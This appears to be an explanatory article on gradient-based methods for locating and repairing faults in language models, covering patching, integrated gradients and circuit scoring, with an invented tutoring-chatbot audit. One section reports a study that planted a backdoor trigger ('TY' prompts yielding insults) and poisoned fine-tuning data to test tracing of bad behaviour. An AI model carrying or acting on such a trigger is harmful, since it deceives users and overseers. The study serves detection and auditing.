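# Gradient-based localisation and repair as auditing tools for language models: how valid are they?

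## What is an audit by localisation and repair?

In an audit by localisation and repair, an auditor examines a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and must report whether it has faults that matter. The auditor collects cases in which the model misbehaves, calculates which part of the model contributes most to the misbehaviour, changes that part, and checks whether the misbehaviour has gone. Localisation is the claim that a fault depends mainly on certain named parts of the model. Repair is a change to the model's stored numbers, meant to remove the fault and leave other behaviour alone.

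Pairing localisation with repair comes from software engineering, where a programmer finds the lines of code responsible for a bug and then rewrites them. *IRepair* (Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to language models, arguing that ordinary retraining does needless damage because it alters every part of a model indiscriminately. The analogy is imperfect because nobody wrote a model's inner workings. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks, notes that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. These mechanisms can give right answers for bad reasons, as in the review's example of image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Such a model would pass a test on ordinary photographs,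 which is the main argument for examining a model's internals.

### Inside a language model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It generates text by selecting a token, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. The computation runs through a stack of layers, also called transformer blocks. Each token enters the stack as a list of numbers, and each layer adds its output to those numbers.

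A layer has two main parts, a set of attention heads and a feed-forward block. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. A head computes three lists for each token, a query, a key and a value. It multiplies a token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, uses the softmax function to turn the products into shares that sum to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. In the simple form that Imtiaz and colleagues give, it computes max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂. It multiplies the list x by one table of numbers, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second table. Each number in the middle of that calculation is the output of one neuron.

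The tables W₁ and W₂ hold weights, the numbers learned in training, which stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular prompt. A repair changes weights, but an auditor has to read activations to see what the model did with a given question.

A component is any part that a method can single out: a layer, a head, a neuron, a connection, a single weight, or a learned feature, meaning a pattern of activation that may spread over many neurons. The choice of unit affects what a finding means. Sharkey and colleagues warn that single neurons and attention heads tend to respond to several unrelated things, so networks do not divide naturally along the lines of their architecture. An auditor who reports "layer 15" has identified a part of the architecture that may do many jobs.

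### The loss and the gradient

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a number called the loss. For a language model, the usual loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each token, averaged over the tokens of a text. The loss is near zero when the model gave the text a high probability. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is how fast the loss would change if that weight alone changed slightly.

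Suppose a tiny model chooses between "yes" and "no" with only two weights. It multiplies each weight by an input, adds the products into a score z, and converts the score into a probability of "yes" with the formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the weights are 0.5 and −2 and the inputs are 2 and 0.5, then z = (0.5 × 2) + (−2 × 0.5) = 0, so p = 0.5, and the loss for the answer "yes" is −ln 0.5, or about 0.693. The gradient entry for each weight is −(1 − p) times its input, or −1.0 for the first weight and −0.25 for the second. Raising the first weight by 0.1 should therefore lower the loss by about 0.1, and the actual fall is 0.095. Raising the second weight by the same amount lowers the loss by only 0.025.

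A gradient measures how sensitive the loss is to a weight, not how large the weight is. The second weight is four times as large as the first but has a quarter of the gradient. A gradient is also a local estimate, so it can be inaccurate for larger changes. If the first weight rises by 1 instead of 0.1, the gradient predicts that the loss will fall by 1.0, which is more than the entire loss, but it actually falls by 0.57.

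An attribution is a score that estimates how much a component or an input contributed to a given output. Researchers have several formulas for turning gradients into attributions. All of them are appealing because they take little compute, since one backward pass through the model yields the gradient for every weight.

### The procedure

With those terms in place, the audit has five steps:

1. Collect failures, meaning prompts together with the bad responses to them.
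2. Score every component for its contribution to those responses.
3. Pick the component with the highest score.
4. Change the weights of that component and hold the rest fixed.
5. Retest the changed model, on the fault and on ordinary tasks.

IRepair is a published example that targets toxic language. Imtiaz and colleagues start from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one toxic and one acceptable. They compute the loss on the toxic response, measure the overall size of the gradient within each transformer block, and select the block where it is largest. They then train only that block, while limiting how far the model's output probabilities may drift. They repeat the selection on every training pass, so the chosen block can change during the repair.

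They report that this reduced toxicity by 43.6% more than the next best method, direct preference optimisation, which trains the whole model to make good responses more likely than bad ones. They also report 46% less damage to general performance. The tests covered one kind of fault in three small models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families, with 800 million to 1.6 billion weights. General performance was measured by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts ordinary text, so harm to a narrower skill could easily be missed.

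The paper reports that errors concentrate in a minority of layers, with 773% more "error density" in the top fifth than in the rest. It also argues that a fixed choice of layer is inadequate because errors are dispersed through the model. A repair tool can work despite both findings, but the lack of a fixed target makes it harder for an auditor to name the faulty component.

### An invented case

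The following case is invented, numbers included. A tutoring chatbot runs on a model with 24 layers. Parents complain that it confirms wrong sums. For example, when a child types that 17 + 26 makes 44 and asks whether that is right, the chatbot says yes. An auditor writes 400 prompts of this kind and sets half of them aside for the retest. On the other 200, the model confirms the wrong sum 140 times. When she asks for the same 200 sums without suggesting an answer, it gets 194 right, so weak arithmetic does not explain why it confirms wrong sums.

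She computes the loss on the confirming replies, takes the gradient and uses it to score the layers. Layer 15 scores highest. She trains only that layer on corrected replies, then tests the model on the 200 prompts she had set aside. The original model confirmed the wrong sum in 138 of them, and the repaired model does so in 6. Its score on a general school quiz is unchanged. She drafts her verdict: "Layer 15 made the model confirm wrong sums. We repaired it. The model is fit for use."

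### Four claims in one verdict

The auditor has good evidence for at most two of the four claims in that draft: that a fault exists, that it depends on this component, that changing this component removes it, and that no other serious fault remains.

She could establish that the fault existed from the model's behaviour alone. But she couldn't tell from her transcripts where in the model it was, because all 24 layers took part in every one of the 140 bad replies.

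Her gradient score is weak evidence for dependence. A high score means that small changes to layer 15's weights would shift the probability of the bad reply. The score could be just as high if layer 15 produced the "yes" in reply to any question, including correct sums. She could check this quickly by scoring the layers again on correct sums. Activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from another run, is a more direct check. The auditor could run the model on the plain question, save layer 15's activation, insert it into the run with the child's wrong answer, and see whether the model stops agreeing.

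Even if it does stop, changing the layer's weights may not remove the fault, because other layers may produce the same agreement by another route. The change may also damage something else that layer 15 does. Only the retest provides evidence on either point, and only for the kinds of prompts it includes. Two hundred bare sums provide little evidence about sums within a word problem. A successful repair also doesn't show that the fault was in layer 15, because the auditor never gave layer 9 the same training, which might have worked equally well.

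The audit provides almost no support for the claim that the repaired model is "fit for use". The model may still agree with wrong dates or wrong drug doses. It may have started contradicting children whose sums are right, which a retest containing only wrong sums cannot reveal. It may also have faults unrelated to agreement. The procedure begins with failures that somebody has already collected, and every later step concerns those failures. To clear a model, an auditor would need to search for faults that nobody has described, and none of the five steps does this.

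### Reliability and validity

A method is reliable if it gives the same answer when repeated, and valid if that answer is right. The auditor could test reliability by rerunning her analysis with a fresh batch of prompts or a different seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training or analysis. A method that named the last layer of every model would be perfectly reliable but useless. Similarly, if layer 15 tops the list in ten successive runs, the same bias may have put it there each time.

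To measure an audit method's validity, researchers need to know beforehand which models are faulty. They can test the method on models with a planted fault, which they introduced deliberately, and on healthy controls, which are known to lack the fault. Two measures from medical testing summarise the results. Sensitivity is the share of faulty models that the method flags, and specificity is the share of healthy models that it clears. If a method flags 18 of 20 models with a planted fault and 5 of 20 healthy controls, its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 75%. An auditor who reported only the sensitivity would omit that the method also flagged a quarter of the healthy models.

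As they stand, the five steps are weakest on specificity. The selection rule used by Imtiaz and colleagues has no threshold and always returns the highest-scoring block, so it will return a block even for a healthy model, given any set of bad responses to score. They present the lack of a threshold as an advantage because tuning a cut-off on a large model takes a lot of compute, and for repair it is one. A high score doesn't show that a model is faulty either. In the two-weight example, the gradient grows with 1 − p, so with the same inputs, a model that gave the bad answer one time in a hundred would score nearly twice as high as one that gave it half the time. To tell faulty models from healthy ones, an audit has to use failure counts or a comparison with healthy controls.

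### Audits enter the law

Independent audits of the largest AI developers are becoming a legal requirement in the United States. On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require them every year, according to the law firm Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. Starting in 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this requirement to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. California followed on 9 September with AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors and bars unregistered auditors starting in 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The California law does not require developers to commission audits, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

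In both states, the audit examines a company's compliance and internal controls. The Illinois Act defines "model weight" and requires developers to describe how they protect weights from theft, but its audit clause mentions neither weights nor activations. The clause grants access to "all materials reasonably necessary", which an auditor might interpret broadly enough to include both. California may go further, since a state report of November 2026 recommends licensed auditors with sufficient access to the models themselves, though UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the proposals are not binding until legislators act. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would place outside evaluators inside the laboratories, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

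Localisation and repair are most likely to be used under a less conspicuous clause of the Illinois Act, which requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess "the effectiveness of mitigations". A repair is a mitigation, and a developer that says it has trained a dangerous behaviour out of a model is claiming that a change removed a fault. An outside assessor will have to decide what evidence to accept for that claim.

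## How do gradients point to a part of a model?

A gradient score estimates how much a model's output would change if a researcher changed one component while the model was running. Large models have thousands of attention heads and millions of neurons, so testing them one at a time is slow. Gradients provide separate estimates for all of them at once.

A simple function shows how the estimates can be right or wrong. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, as in a simple feed-forward block. The function equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. Suppose x is the activation of one neuron and f(x) is the probability of a bad reply. The activation is 2 on a prompt that triggers the fault and 0 on a similar prompt that doesn't. Since f(2) = 1 and f(0) = 0, the neuron's true effect is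 1, so a good method should give it a score of 1.

### Activation patching

Activation patching is the experiment itself. It needs two prompts that are as alike as possible but lead to different outputs. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, use pairs such as "The keys on the cabinet", which a model should continue with "are", and "The key on the cabinet", which it should continue with "is". Researchers call the prompt under study "clean" and its partner "corrupted". The procedure has three steps:

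1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the component's activation, e_corr.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and record a metric L, such as the loss or the gap between the scores for "are" and "is".
3. Run the clean prompt again, overwrite the component's activation with e_corr, and record L again.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) writes the score as |L(x_clean | do(E = e_corr)) − L(x_clean)|. The "do" comes from causal inference and means that the researcher set the activation by hand. In the small example, overwriting the 2 with a 0 changes the output from 1 to 0, so the score is 1.

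The score depends on the choice of partner prompt. For the tutoring chatbot, pairing a wrong sum with the plain question works better than pairing it with a right sum, because the chatbot replies differently to the two prompts. It says yes to both the wrong sum and the right one, so a patch between those would have no difference in output to transfer.

Each component needs its own forward pass (one run of the model from prompt to output). This is practical for 24 layers, but not for every neuron in a large model over hundreds of prompts.

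### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is activation patching in the opposite direction. The researcher damages a whole run and then repairs one activation at a time. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where a model recalls facts. They ran the model three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right continuation is "Seattle".

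In the clean run, they saved every activation. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model usually lost the answer. In the third run they kept the noise but restored one activation, at one layer and one token, to its clean value. If P is the probability of the right answer in the clean run, P* in the corrupted run and P*ᵣ in the run with the restoration, then:

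- total effect = P − P*
- indirect effect = P*ᵣ − P*

The total effect is the damage the noise does, and the indirect effect is how much of that damage a single activation can undo.

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, completed correctly. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, and they report a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activation at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the total. At that token, the recovery peaked at 6.6 points for feed-forward blocks and 1.6 points for attention.

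A peak at one layer marks the middle of a band of layers. Restoring the output of a single feed-forward block had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at a time to get the 6.6 points. Some high scores are also trivial. The model computes its answer from the last layer's activation at the last token, so restoring that activation always restores the answer, whatever the fact.

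The method requires a lot of computation. A ten-token prompt in a 48-layer model has 480 activations to restore, and Meng and colleagues repeated each trace with ten samples of noise. That makes 4,800 forward passes for one fact and nearly five million for a thousand facts. The noise also has to be strong. When Meng and colleagues reduced it to the normal spread of the model's token representations, the total effect became too small to divide among components.

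### The gradient norm

The auditor of the tutoring chatbot used a much cheaper score, the gradient norm of each layer, as IRepair does. For each layer ℓ, she squares the gradient entries of that layer's weights, adds them up and takes the square root:

Gₗ = √(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²)

The two-weight model has gradient entries of −1.0 and −0.25, so its gradient norm is √(1.0 + 0.0625), or about 1.03. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradient norm of every layer.

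The norm is the fastest rate at which the loss can change when the layer's weights change slightly. This makes it a natural guide for repair, since training can affect the bad reply a lot through small changes to a layer with a large norm. But it doesn't involve comparing two prompts, so it doesn't estimate what any patch would do. Suppose the neuron in the small example has a weight w, so that f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − wx), with w = 1. At x = 2, small changes in w leave the output at 1, so the gradient for w is zero, even though switching the neuron off would remove the bad reply entirely.

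Norms also depend on how the auditor combines examples. If a weight has a gradient of +1 on one failing prompt and −1 on another, averaging the gradients first gives a norm of 0, while averaging the two norms gives 1. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, that norms shrink as responses get longer, because an example's gradient is an average over its tokens. In a mixed set of failures, a short "Yes, that's right" would therefore tend to count for more than a paragraph of mistaken praise.

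### Attribution patching

A gradient can estimate the effect of a patch if the researcher also takes into account how far the patch would move the activation. Attribution patching multiplies the two. Hanna and colleagues credit the technique for connections to Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, and Syed and colleagues give the general formula:

L(x_clean | do(E = e_corr)) ≈ L(x_clean) + (e_corr − e_clean)ᵀ ∂L/∂e_clean

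This is a first-order Taylor estimate, which replaces a curve with its tangent line at one point. If an activation would change by 0.3 and the slope of the metric is 2, the estimated effect on the metric is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. When the activation is a list of numbers, the researcher multiplies each change by its own slope and adds the products.

The slope here is the gradient with respect to an activation. The backward pass works from the loss back through the layers, computing the gradient for each activation before the gradients for the weights that produced it. Researchers can save these activation gradients without extra computation. Attribution patching therefore takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass on the clean prompt, however many components the model has.

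The estimate fails on the small example. The patch would move the activation from 2 to 0, a change of −2, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is 0. Using the slope at x = 0 doesn't help either. That slope is 1, so the estimated effect of moving from 0 to 2 is 2, twice the true size.

The same problem can make every component's score zero at once. Some researchers measure a patch's effect by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their original values. Before any patch, the divergence is zero, its minimum, so the slope is zero for every component. Syed and colleagues avoided this by choosing a separate metric for each task, such as the gap between the model's scores for a right and a wrong answer.

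### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy for flat spots was to measure the slope at many points and average the results. The points lie on a straight line between the actual input x and a baseline x′, a reference that represents the absence of any signal. For an image, the baseline might be a black picture, and for text it might be a list of zeros in place of each word. The integrated gradient for input i is:

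(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the small example, the input goes from 0 to 2, and the slope is 1 for the first half of that route and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5 and the input changes by 2, so the score is 1, which is correct.

A computer approximates the integral with an average over evenly spaced points, and each point requires a forward and a backward pass. With five points in the small example (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0), the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the score is 0.8. With 25 points, the score is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the exact value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system.

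Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, which means the scores of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), the total change in the output. An auditor can use this to check the arithmetic, and add more points along the route if the sum is off. But a correct total doesn't guarantee a sensible division among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assign the whole change to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the route. The Shapley–Shubik method, which changes one input at a time and averages over every possible order, gives each input half. Both answers add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one over the other is "somewhat subjective".

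They defended the straight line as the only route that always gives equal scores to inputs with identical roles. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offer new sets of conditions that do single out the method. According to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), a curved route keeps the method's other main guarantees, including completeness, and may lose only the equal treatment of inputs with identical roles. An auditor who reports an integrated gradient should therefore also report its baseline and route.

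The method helped Sundararajan and colleagues find a fault in a network that predicts how molecules behave. They noticed that several atoms had identical scores despite having different neighbours. This prompted them to examine the network's architecture, and they found that it was not combining information about atoms and their bonds properly.

That case concerned inputs. If two networks give identical outputs on every input, the method is guaranteed to assign identical input scores for both, however differently they work inside. This guarantee doesn't help with scoring internal components, because the two networks may not have corresponding components.

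### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, applied integrated gradients to the neurons in feed-forward blocks. They studied BERT-base, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks, using prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They used a baseline of zero and scored each neuron by:

Attr(wᵢ) = w̄ᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄ᵢ)/∂wᵢ dα

where w̄ᵢ is the neuron's actual activation and P is the probability of the right answer, "Dublin". They used 20 points for the average. They then reduced the scores to a short list for each fact:

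1. Score the neurons on several differently worded prompts for the same fact, about nine on average.
2. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score above a fifth of the highest score.
3. Keep only the neurons that pass on a large share of the prompts, initially 70%.
4. Raise or lower that share until the average number of neurons per fact is between two and five.

The third step removes neurons that respond to the wording of one prompt. Because of the fourth, the small number of neurons reflects how the procedure was set. Dai and colleagues got an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864, after tuning the procedure to give a number in that range.

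They then tested the selected neurons by changing their activations. Setting the activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. When they selected neurons by activation size alone, both interventions changed the probability by less than 2%. This is good evidence that neurons with high gradient scores have a causal effect, but weaker evidence that they store the fact, since about 70% of the original probability remained when they were set to zero.

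Most of the neurons Dai and colleagues identified were in the top layers, whereas Meng and colleagues found their early peak in the middle ones. The two studies used different models, so their results don't have to agree, but they also looked at different positions in the text. Dai and colleagues scored neurons only at the blank, so they could not have found the peak that Meng and colleagues found at the last token of the subject.

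If the formula is taken literally and only one neuron moves between zero and its actual value, the integral is exactly the change in P, which a researcher could measure faster with a single patch that sets the neuron to zero. Integrated gradients save time only when many neurons move together and share the same passes. Dai and colleagues report 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts, which implies that neurons shared passes, since treating each one separately would take more than six million passes. When neurons move together, each neuron's score depends on the values of the others along the route, and only the sum of the scores corresponds to a measurable effect.

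### Scoring connections

Many researchers want to know how components work together as well as which ones matter. They look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that carries out one task. This means scoring connections, which far outnumber components. Each component receives the summed output of all the earlier ones, and an attention head receives it three times, for its query, key and value. GPT-2 small, which is often used for this work, has 156 attention heads and feed-forward blocks but 32,491 connections. Patching the connections one at a time would take 32,491 forward passes for each pair of prompts.

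Edge attribution patching (EAP) does the job in three passes. ("Edge" is the mathematical term for a connection in a network.) The steps are:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the output z′ of every component.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and save the output z of every component.
3. Run a backward pass from the loss on the clean prompt and save the gradient at the input of every component.
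4. Score the connection from component u to component v as (z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ ∇ᵥL.
5. Sort the connections by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, and keep the top k as the circuit.

Three passes are enough because components add their outputs together. Patching the connection from u to v changes v's input by exactly z′ᵤ − zᵤ, and the gradient of the loss at v's input is the same whichever component causes the change. One saved difference can therefore be reused for every connection out of u, and one saved gradient for every connection into the same input of v. If u's output would change by (1, −2) and the gradient at v is (0.5, 0.1), the score is their dot product, 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. After the three passes, all 32,491 scores are computed this way.

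The last step always returns k connections, even for a task that has no compact circuit, so researchers test the circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the whole model's behaviour on the task when it runs alone. They run the clean prompt, leave the circuit's connections intact and overwrite all the others with values from the corrupted run. Hanna and colleagues compute faithfulness as (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the circuit's performance and b and b′ are the whole model's performance on clean and corrupted prompts. The score is 1 if the circuit matches the whole model and 0 if it does no better than the corrupted run. Hanna and colleagues aimed for a score of at least 0.85 with 1–2% of the connections.

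EAP has the same weakness as attribution patching: it gives a connection a score near zero if the loss happens to be flat on the clean prompt. Hanna and colleagues combined it with integrated gradients to get EAP-IG. Instead of taking the gradient only on the clean prompt, they averaged it over m blends of the two prompts:

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ × (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(s′ + (k/m)(s − s′)), for k = 1 to m

Here s and s′ are the lists of numbers that represent the clean and corrupted prompts when they enter the model. A computer can average these numbers to make blends that nobody could write as a prompt, such as 40% "keys" and 60% "key". Hanna and colleagues used five blends, which makes the method about five times as slow as EAP. Five points also gave 0.8 in the small example, where attribution patching gave 0. Blending also makes the Kullback–Leibler divergence usable, because it is no longer at its minimum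 on a blended prompt.

They also replaced the simple sort used for selection with a greedy search, then deleted components left with no incoming or no outgoing connections. On six simple tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were generally at least as faithful as EAP's. Unlike integrated gradients, EAP-IG does not guarantee that the scores add up to the total change in the loss. This is because the inputs move in a straight line from one prompt to the other, but the activations deep inside the model may not, and EAP-IG multiplies every average slope by the same fixed difference.

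### Tracing a fault to training examples

An auditor may also want to know which training examples taught the model to misbehave. If two examples push the weights in the same direction, training on one should make the other more likely, so earlier methods compared the examples' weight gradients. But a weight gradient can have billions of entries, and the influence of one example is spread thinly over them. *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, a 2026 poster at the machine-learning conference ICLR, introduced Representation Gradient Tracing, which uses activations and their gradients instead.

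Li and colleagues first choose a layer. On a small sample of prompts, they measure how similar each layer's activations are to those of the layer before, and take the layer where the similarity is lowest. If there is no single lowest point, they use the last layer. For each training example, they save two lists of numbers from that layer: the activation H at the last token of the prompt, and the gradient g of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the response. The activation summarises the request, and the gradient shows how the activation would have to change to begin that response. Joined end to end, the two lists form a signature h. They build the same signature for the failing prompt and its bad response, then rank the training examples by:

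influence = cos(h_train, h_test)

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

To test the ranking, they planted bad examples in the data used to fine-tune three models with 7 or 8 billion weights (Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3). One set contained compliant answers to dangerous requests. Another created a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, by pairing prompts that began with "TY" with responses that contained an insult. Two more sets contained false facts, one replacing silver's symbol "Ag" with "Na" and the other replacing Canada with Korea. After training, the models showed the planted behaviour on 78% to 100% of test prompts. The table gives the share of the 100 top-ranked examples that were planted, as a range over the three models.

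| Planted data | Share of training set | Representation Gradient Tracing | Best of seven rival scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to dangerous requests | 250 of 5,000 | 98–100% | 43–56% |
| Backdoor | 250 of 5,000 | 99.9–100% | 5–10% |
| "Na" for "Ag" | 100 of 1,000 | 94–98% | 39–53% |
| Korea for Canada | 100 of 1,000 | 88–92% | 34–45% |

Random picks would score 5% in the first two rows and 10% in the others, so the rival methods were close to chance on the backdoor. The new method was also often faster. When Li and colleagues trained all the weights of a 7-billion-weight model, the new method took 0.43 hours, against 140 for LESS, the strongest rival on dangerous requests. On a 70-billion-weight model with a lighter form of training, LESS was slightly faster, at 4.76 hours against 4.97, but only 38% of its top 100 were planted examples, against 98.5% for the new method.

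These results are impressive, but the planted examples were easy to recognise. Every backdoor example began with the same two letters, so an auditor who had noticed the trigger could have found all 250 with a text search. Li and colleagues describe the retrieved examples as causes, but they tested only the ranking. They could have tested causation by deleting those examples, retraining the model and checking whether the behaviour disappeared. They also used the unpoisoned models only to measure how often the bad behaviour appeared without planted data, so the results don't show what the method would return for a model with nothing to find. They acknowledge that they have not tried the method on the trillions of tokens used in a model's initial training, or on biases that build up from many ordinary examples.

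### Costs and meanings compared

The passes in this table are for one pair of prompts, or for one example if the method doesn't use pairs.

| Method | Unit scored | Passes needed | What the score approximates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Any component | One forward pass per component, plus one for each prompt | Nothing: it measures the effect of the patch directly |
| Causal tracing | Activation at one layer and token | One forward pass per activation, for each sample of noise | Nothing: it measures how much of the lost probability the activation restores |
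| Gradient norm | A layer's weights | One forward and one backward for all layers | How fast the loss can change when the layer's weights move slightly |
| Attribution patching | Any component | Two forward and one backward for all components | The effect of activation patching, from the slope at one point |
| Integrated gradients | Inputs or activations | One forward and one backward per point, usually at 20 to 300 points | Each unit's share of the change in output between the baseline and the actual value |
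| Knowledge neurons | Feed-forward neurons | One forward and one backward at each of 20 points, for each group of neurons that move together | The effect of setting the neuron to zero |
| EAP | Connections | Two forward and one backward for all connections | The effect of patching the connection, from the slope at one point |
| EAP-IG | Connections | About five times as many as EAP | The effect of patching the connection, from slopes averaged between two prompts |
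| Representation Gradient Tracing | Training examples | One forward and one backward per training example | How much the example contributed to the bad response |

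## When do attribution scores point to the wrong part?

An attribution score can mislead an auditor in two ways. The gradient may be a poor estimate of a patch's effect, in which case running the patch will reveal the error. Or the patch may be a poor test of what the component does, because other components make up for its loss, so the result of running the patch will be misleading too.

Patching every component is too slow in a large model, so *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) recommends using attribution patching to shortlist components and then patching those. The second step removes false positives, which are components with high scores but little effect, but it can't recover components that have a large effect and scored too low to make the list (false negatives).

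### Saturated attention

The flat spots that make attribution patching fail often occur in attention heads, because softmax hardly responds to small changes once one token has nearly all the attention.

If a head divides its attention between two tokens whose attention scores differ by a, the first token's share is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). When a is 8, the share is 0.9997 and the slope is 0.0003. If a patch changes a to −2, the share falls to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. Attribution patching multiplies the change of −10 by the slope and predicts a drop of 0.003, which is about 260 times too small.

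Kramár and colleagues found this problem in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion weights. On a prompt that asks for a city's country, they ranked components by gradient score and by true effect. Many of the components that attribution patching underrated were keys and queries whose patches shifted a lot of attention. The remedy is to recompute the softmax with the patched key or query and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. In the example, this replaces the predicted drop of 0.003 with the true drop of 0.88. Correcting all the keys and queries takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

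### Effects that cancel

A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers. If the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one can bring the estimated total close to zero. Suppose a head raises the score for a bad reply by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, for a true effect of 0.10. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01.

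To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues use a method called GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the scores. In a 24-layer model, it would raise the estimate in the example from 0.01 to about 0.05. On the city prompt, it recovered three neurons in Pythia-12B whose effects had been badly underestimated. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which is the pattern cancellation would produce. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

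AtP* combines the softmax correction with GradDrop. It can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues also estimate how large a missed effect could be. They patch random groups of components and compare the results for groups with and without each low-scoring component. If the effects of separate components roughly add up, this gives an upper limit on the missed effect at a chosen confidence level, such as 99%.

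Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights, using a handful of prompt sets, several of which contained only one pair. They tested only small components, such as neurons and the queries, keys and values of attention heads. They are less confident about attribution patching for whole layers, where they suggest ordinary patching.

### Curvature in the rest of the network

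Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that remedies aimed at the patched component miss most of the error. The larger source is how the rest of the network responds, which they estimate by adding a curvature term to the usual formula:

effect of patch ≈ gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient at the activation, δ is the change the patch makes, and H is the Hessian, a table of how each entry of g changes as the activations change. One extra backward pass gives Hδ without building the full table.

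Dividing the size of the second term by the size of the first gives a reliability score. A score near 0 means that curvature makes little difference, and a score near 1 means that the correction is about as large as the estimate. Zhang and Wang estimate every component's effect by attribution patching, then correct only the estimates with high scores.

In the attention example, if the model's output is the first token's share, the first term is −0.003 and the second is −0.017. Their ratio is 5, so the method correctly flags the estimate. But the corrected estimate is only −0.02, while the true effect is −0.88. Zhang and Wang therefore offer a version that divides the patch into steps and applies the correction at each one. With five steps, the estimate is −0.95, within 8% of the true effect.

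Across three model families, curvature measured through the whole network differed from curvature at the component by a factor of 2 to 66, and the two were almost uncorrelated. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights, the five-step version reduced attribution patching's error by up to 82%. Integrated gradients would take an estimated 25 days per task on one graphics processor at that scale.

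Other researchers have changed how the scores are estimated. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for dividing an output among the parts that produced it. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) uses the errors found from a few real patches to adjust the remaining scores. It also warns that accurate scores for individual components don't guarantee a faithful circuit.

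### When removing one part changes nothing

That warning matters most when two components do the same job. Suppose a and b both push the model towards a bad reply, and the strength of the reply is:

y = min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1

Suppose a model's output is y = min(1, a + b), where components a and b both equal 1. The sum is 2, so y is 1. Setting either component to zero leaves y = min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so each has an effect of 0 on its own. Setting both to zero gives y = 0, so the pair has an effect of 1.

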